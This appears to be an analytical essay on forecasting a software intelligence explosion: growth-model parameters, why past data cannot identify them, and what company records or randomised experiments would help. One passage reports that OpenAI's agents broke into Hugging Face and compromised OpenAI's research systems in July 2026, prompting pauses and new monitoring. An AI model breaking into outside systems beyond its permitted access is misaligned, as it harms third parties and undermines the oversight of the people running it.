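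### How big would an explosion be?

The AI Futures Model covers the years before full automation in detail. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start at the point where AI can do all AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher. Compute then stays fixed, and research labour grows in proportion to software. With Cobb-Douglas research input, each doubling of software takes

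2^(p × (1/r_cog − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, and r_cog is the return to research counting labour alone. Their median values are 0.3 and 1.2. They take software to have been doubling every three months, in units where a doubling is worth as much as twice the number of AI workers, and expect full automation to speed this up eightfold. The first doubling therefore takes 11 days, and each later one about 3 per cent less than the last. The return falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

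The median return of 1.2 began as an estimate from data and then went through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

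Each step has a reason, but the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of one. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Their simulations give a 57 per cent chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and an 18 per cent chance that it compresses at least ten. They conclude that a large acceleration is likely, but that a thirtyfold one would need a major change in how AI works.

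The one-year results depend little on feedback and would be almost the same if the software speed-up stayed at its initial level. Since software accounts for half of recent progress in the model, three years of progress in one requires software to advance six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up is drawn from a range of 2 to 32, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so it has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding six. Ten years of progress in one requires a speed-up of 20, which the initial value has a 17 per cent chance of exceeding. Runs that accelerate seem to offset runs that slow down. Feedback matters much more over shorter periods. The chance of three years' progress in four months is 41 per cent in the simulations, but would be about 21 per cent at a constant speed.

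The initial speed-up therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and its estimate rests mainly on five researchers' guesses about how much such an AI workforce would help. Their answers imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of 10 or 28, depending on the wording. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy improvements. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and consider the distance to the ceiling especially uncertain.

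### Adding investment and the wider economy

Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, and the AI Futures Model takes compute growth from a projection. In GATE, from Epoch AI, investment responds to what AI can do. The AI Futures Model lacks this feedback, so Lifland adjusts its forecasts using his own judgement. In December he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43 to 60 per cent, largely because AI might also speed up chip production and the rest of the economy.

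GATE and Davidson's 2023 model both use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training compute full automation would need, as Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast did. They assume a gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them. With its median settings, GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034. The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends a better guide than brain comparisons now that AI performs so many tasks. It also notes that neither model's authors claim to describe well what happens after full automation.

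Davidson's model also gives a rough idea of how much such forecasts can change with newer data. With his original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, using the newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast shifted by about a decade even though growth in the inputs was one of the easier things to measure.

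## Why the data do not determine the parameters, and which data would

Nobody has estimated the parameters of an AI growth model jointly from one body of data and then tested the result on later observations. This is partly because of secrecy and a short record. It is also because several parameters are not identified, meaning that even far more data of the same kind could not determine their values.

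### Two models with the same past

If a company's software efficiency has tripled every year while its research input has grown 2.5-fold, dividing the growth rates gives a return to research, r, of about 1.2. A model with λ = 1 and β = 0.83 reproduces this history, and so does one with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, because both have the same r.

Now suppose research input jumps tenfold overnight, then keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. At a given level of efficiency, the pace of progress is proportional to R^λ, so it rises tenfold if λ is 1 but only twofold (10^0.3) if λ is 0.3. The table shows the pace after the jump as a multiple of the old pace, and efficiency as a multiple of what it would have been without the jump.

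| Time since the jump | Pace, λ = 1 | Pace, λ = 0.3 | Efficiency, λ = 1 | Efficiency, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Many years | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

With λ = 1 the burst is very large but brief, because the matching β of 0.83 quickly makes the remaining ideas harder to find. Efficiency eventually rises to about 16 times its old level (10^1.2) in both models, since the total rise depends only on r. After a year both models predict a pace 1.6 times the old one, so measuring the pace then would not distinguish them. An analyst would need measurements from the first few months, or a good record of the total rise in efficiency. Most published estimates of software progress are averages over several years.

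The value of β also depends on the scale used for technology. Tadepalli works with a general level of AI technology, A, which has no natural units. Replacing every value of A with its square would halve both β and η, the exponent that converts technology into efficiency, without changing any prediction. Growth data can therefore determine λη/β, but not β or η alone.

Defining A as the inverse of training compute fixes its scale, but the analyst then needs a separate estimate of how much improvements in training add to AI labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) find it frustrating that nobody knows how a single measure should weigh cheaper training, cheaper running and new abilities.

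### Inputs that grow together

When every research input grows at a steady rate, the historical record isn't enough to determine how much each one contributed. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and its compute by 1.3. If the pace of discovery has an elasticity of 0.60 with respect to staff and 0.10 with respect to compute, it grows by 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 1.3, or 0.64 log points a year. Elasticities of 0.10 and 0.43 also give 0.64, so they fit the same history. But if only research labour grew tenfold, discovery would speed up about fourfold under the first pair of elasticities and by only about a quarter under the second. The elasticity of substitution, σ, has no effect on the record when labour and compute grow at the same rate.

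A longer record may not solve this. Research that Josephson describes suggests that the biggest algorithmic gains also take the most compute to find. If so, big gains in software will tend to come in the same years as big gains in compute, and the two will stay hard to separate.

### Companies choose their inputs

To estimate λ, an analyst compares periods of more and less research effort and assumes that nothing else relevant differed between them. But companies choose how much effort to put in, and they probably put in more when they expect it to succeed.

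Suppose λ is really 0.4. One year, a new method makes all research 20 per cent more productive, and the company responds by raising research input 30 per cent. Discovery speeds up by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3^0.4, or 1.33. An analyst who doesn't know about the new method will credit the whole gain to the extra input and calculate λ as ln 1.33/ln 1.3, or about 1.1. If a company instead hires most when progress stalls, the estimate of λ will be too low.

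Estimates of σ based on prices have a similar problem. Whitfill and Wu worry that a general advance in AI research could raise wages by making researchers more valuable, and also let each researcher make good use of more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together even if companies had not substituted compute for researchers.

Their remedy is an instrumental variable, something that shifts the price but affects the company's choice only through the price. They use local wages for skilled labour, adjusted for exchange rates, and argue that pay in one place is unlikely to change how a global AI company's research works. That seems reasonable for London in 2016 but less convincing for San Francisco in 2024, where the AI boom may itself have pushed up skilled pay.

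### Moving targets and worn-out measures

A fit to past data gives an average elasticity, but a forecast requires the current value. Cunningham and colleagues think that ε(R,C), the response of research input to capability, has been rising. If an elasticity rises linearly, the standard error is roughly twice as large for its current value as for its average, so estimating the current value as precisely as the average takes about four times as many observations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest modelling which research tasks companies choose to automate as AI improves, because those choices affect how the elasticity changes.

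The change could also be abrupt. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where AI does almost everything, but one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, still limits overall progress. Automating that task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing any measure of automation.

Most of the series cover only a few years, and often different years. Tadepalli acknowledges that his main figure for inference efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his figure for research staff mostly covers the period since late 2022. If research labour grew by 1.1 log points a year in the later period, rather than the 0.86 he uses, his efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84.

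Benchmarks also stop tracking progress once models saturate them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A replacement benchmark will have a different scale, and joining the two carelessly can produce what looks like an acceleration. Definitions change too. OpenAI changed how it defined an agent's success between its September and November reports.

### Far outside the observed range

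Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply to an automated laboratory because, as Chan and colleagues point out in the paper on intelligence explosions, economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That computing power can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. The calculation assumes that AI as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

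For a company with 2,000 researchers, that would be a ten-thousandfold increase in labour. If nothing else limited progress, it would be 10,000 times as fast with λ = 1 and about 16 times as fast with λ = 0.3. The larger figure is absurd, because experiments take time and some problems have to be solved in sequence. The equation must therefore fail somewhere between the amount of labour in the data and the amount in the forecast, and we can't tell where from historical data.

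### What an acceleration would reveal

An acceleration undermines the usual method of estimating the return to research, which assumes a balanced growth path. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect AI companies to stay on one if feedback from AI becomes strong. But an acceleration also provides the variation that the steady years lacked. The growth rate of efficiency changes according to

d ln g(A)/dt = λ g(R) − β g(A)

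Suppose efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which means that λ and β are equal. Even decades of this steady growth would not determine their shared value, but one unusual year could. Suppose a surge in AI labour raises the growth of research input from 1.1 to 1.7 log points for one year. If efficiency is growing 3.3-fold a year by the end of that year, λ and β are both about 0.15. If it is growing 3.7-fold, they are about 0.36, and if 4.2-fold, about 0.64.

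In practice the measurements aren't good enough. The whole range from 0.15 to 0.64 depends on the difference between 3.3 and 4.2, while published estimates of software progress run from about three to ten times a year. The growth of research input would also be uncertain, because most of the surge would come from AI labour, and nobody knows how much weight to give it.

Other things also change during an acceleration, as hiring and perhaps training data did at Anthropic. And if AI labour runs into different obstacles from human labour, the λ for a surge of agents may differ from the λ for human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return off the balanced path as future work. This measurement will be much easier if companies already have consistent records when the acceleration comes.

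### The cost of better evidence

Several proposals would fill particular gaps. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Cost | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of research managers | Very low | λ, and the weights on labour and compute |
| Company records of staff, spending and compute | Low, apart from the loss of secrecy | Growth of research input, and spending shares |
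| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Low to moderate | Growth of efficiency, and so r |
| Random access to weaker or stronger AI models | Moderate | ε(R,C) |
| Randomised amounts of AI labour | Moderate | The effect of extra labour on fixed compute |
| Randomised compute budgets | High | The effect of compute, and σ if labour varies too |
| Retraining models at several scales | High, very high at the frontier | ε(C,A), and how small a useful experiment can be |

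Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey that would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The last answer gives λ, because doubling both multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ. The other two answers show roughly how much labour and compute each contribute.

But we would learn very little about σ from the answers. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling labour raises research input by 20 per cent when σ is 0.5, by 26 per cent when it is 1 and by 30 per cent when it is 2. It's hard to believe any manager could judge progress that finely. Ten times as many researchers would multiply research input by 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0 respectively, which are easier to tell apart, but managers would be guessing about something they had never seen.

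### Records that companies already have

Much of the data needed for joint estimation probably exists in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories; how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour; and how much models contribute directly to research, which could be measured as the share of technical advances that AI produced. They would also like companies to publish the compute used to train models released since 2024, including the later stages of training, and total research spending with a suitable price index.

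In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, and rate each for feasibility and commercial sensitivity. Four are directly relevant to the growth equation.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
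| Division of compute among uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

No single measure is enough. Compute's share of a company's spending could rise because AI has replaced researchers, because chips have become more expensive, or because the company has wasted chips. Data on how the company divides its compute among uses would help distinguish these cases. The cost of scoring 50 per cent on a test could fall every year while no model ever scored above 75 per cent, so tracking efficiency over time is not enough without also tracking capability.

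Tadepalli's simulations help to decide what to measure first. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in them, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. He measures uncertainty by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of simulations with an explosion. His p is 49 per cent, so the variance is almost at its maximum. Removing 45 per cent of it would leave a forecaster, on average, about as unsure as someone who puts the chance of an explosion at either 83 or 17 per cent.

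This ranking covers only the inputs in his model, over the ranges he chose. Experiment compute isn't in the model, so the ranking doesn't show how much better data on it would help. If the capability return is much lower than he estimates, as Anthropic's automation figures suggest it might be, the inputs behind that return would also matter more. Still, efficiency is a sensible place to start because it is fairly cheap to measure. For inference, a company can run each new model on a fixed set of tests and record the compute needed to reach a given score. Training efficiency costs more to measure, since it can require training extra models that the company will never release.

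### Randomised experiments

Cunningham and colleagues want to measure ε(R,C) with a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. A company could give some researchers a stronger model than others, but the models would need to be far enough apart. Suppose the trial has to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the threshold in their calibration, from their rough value of 9 per cent, and that the natural logarithm of researchers' output has a standard deviation of one. For the difference between these gains to equal two standard errors, the trial would need about 5,600 researchers if the models were one point apart, or about 220 if they were five points apart. Half of the researchers would have to do without the best model, and METR has already found that many developers refuse to work without AI.

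Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Here too, larger differences between budgets would reduce the number of teams needed. With the same variation in output, doubling the budget of half the teams would require about 830 teams to estimate the elasticity with a standard error of 0.1. Multiplying the budget by ten would require only about 75, though each team with the larger budget would use far more compute.

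If the experiment also varies labour, it can provide evidence on σ. Moving people between teams is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead. A company can give a team ten times as many agents one month and remove them the next. This also tests the type of labour that would grow in a software intelligence explosion. But if today's agents can find only certain types of improvement, a poor result might be weak evidence about people or better AI.

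A short experiment can measure λ, the immediate effect of more input, which cannot be estimated from the steady record alone. The stock of ideas hardly changes during the experiment, so it cannot also measure β, but β can be calculated as λ/r, using the value of r from past growth rates.

λ is low partly because different teams chase the same improvements. Giving one team more resources adds little of this duplication, but expanding the whole company would add a lot, so an experiment on teams would probably overestimate λ for the company. Teams also share discoveries, which lowers the estimate from comparing them.

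Ho and Whitfill suggest two other types of experiment. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much apparent software progress comes from better data. The other would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which bears on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Smaller groups can do part of this work, but few organisations can afford the training run needed for a test at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because the growth model itself may be wrong.

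### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

Sometimes an outside event changes a company's inputs without an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Because security concerns caused the fall, estimates based on it should be less biased by companies' tendency to invest more when they expect more progress.

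On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra, a model that it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

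The August restrictions therefore changed what the chips were used for much more than how many were in use. This shows how quickly researchers can move computing power between projects, but little about the overall return to compute. The shift would also make a simple comparison between restricted and unrestricted projects misleading, because the unrestricted projects gained some of the computing power that the restricted ones lost.

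The July pause looks more useful, though much else changed in the same weeks. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested security improvements, and teams had to rearrange their work to fit the new rules. The steep rise in spending on agents that Willison noted also began in July. The effects of a fall in experiments and a surge in AI labour would be hard to separate if both happened at the same time.

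By OpenAI's estimate, new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed for the inference it covers, so a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of that work. The rules took effect on different dates for different workloads, which would help an analyst with access to internal records. They would need weekly figures for compute by use, staff time, agent use and the number of improvements that reached the main training runs. Because discoveries take time to appear in finished models, the records would also have to continue for months after the restrictions.

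### Why the figures stay secret

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold most of this data. Chan and colleagues explain in the paper on metrics that figures for compute use would show rivals how much computing power a company has and how productive its research is. Many leading developers stopped publishing pretraining compute in 2024. A company that is behind may not want to reveal that, and publishing salaries could cause trouble among staff. Companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention, so their reports would need outside checks.

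OpenAI says it has to balance transparency against security and protecting proprietary information, but also that AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports to governments and independent auditors, which would include how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Existing rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify what to report. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies.

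The paper on metrics also suggests confidential reporting, with governments possibly publishing only industry totals. That would protect individual companies but hide differences that could help separate the effects of compute and staff, such as one company's compute doubling while another's stayed level.

Publishing indices might be a better compromise. The growth equations mostly use growth rates and shares, so a company could set each input to 100 in some starting quarter and report only the changes. It would not have to disclose how many chips it owned, although one leaked figure could let rivals work out the rest, and spending shares are also sensitive. If several companies reported quarterly, using fixed definitions and unchanging efficiency tests, analysts could try to fit λ, β and the weights on labour and compute jointly, holding out the last year of data to test the result.
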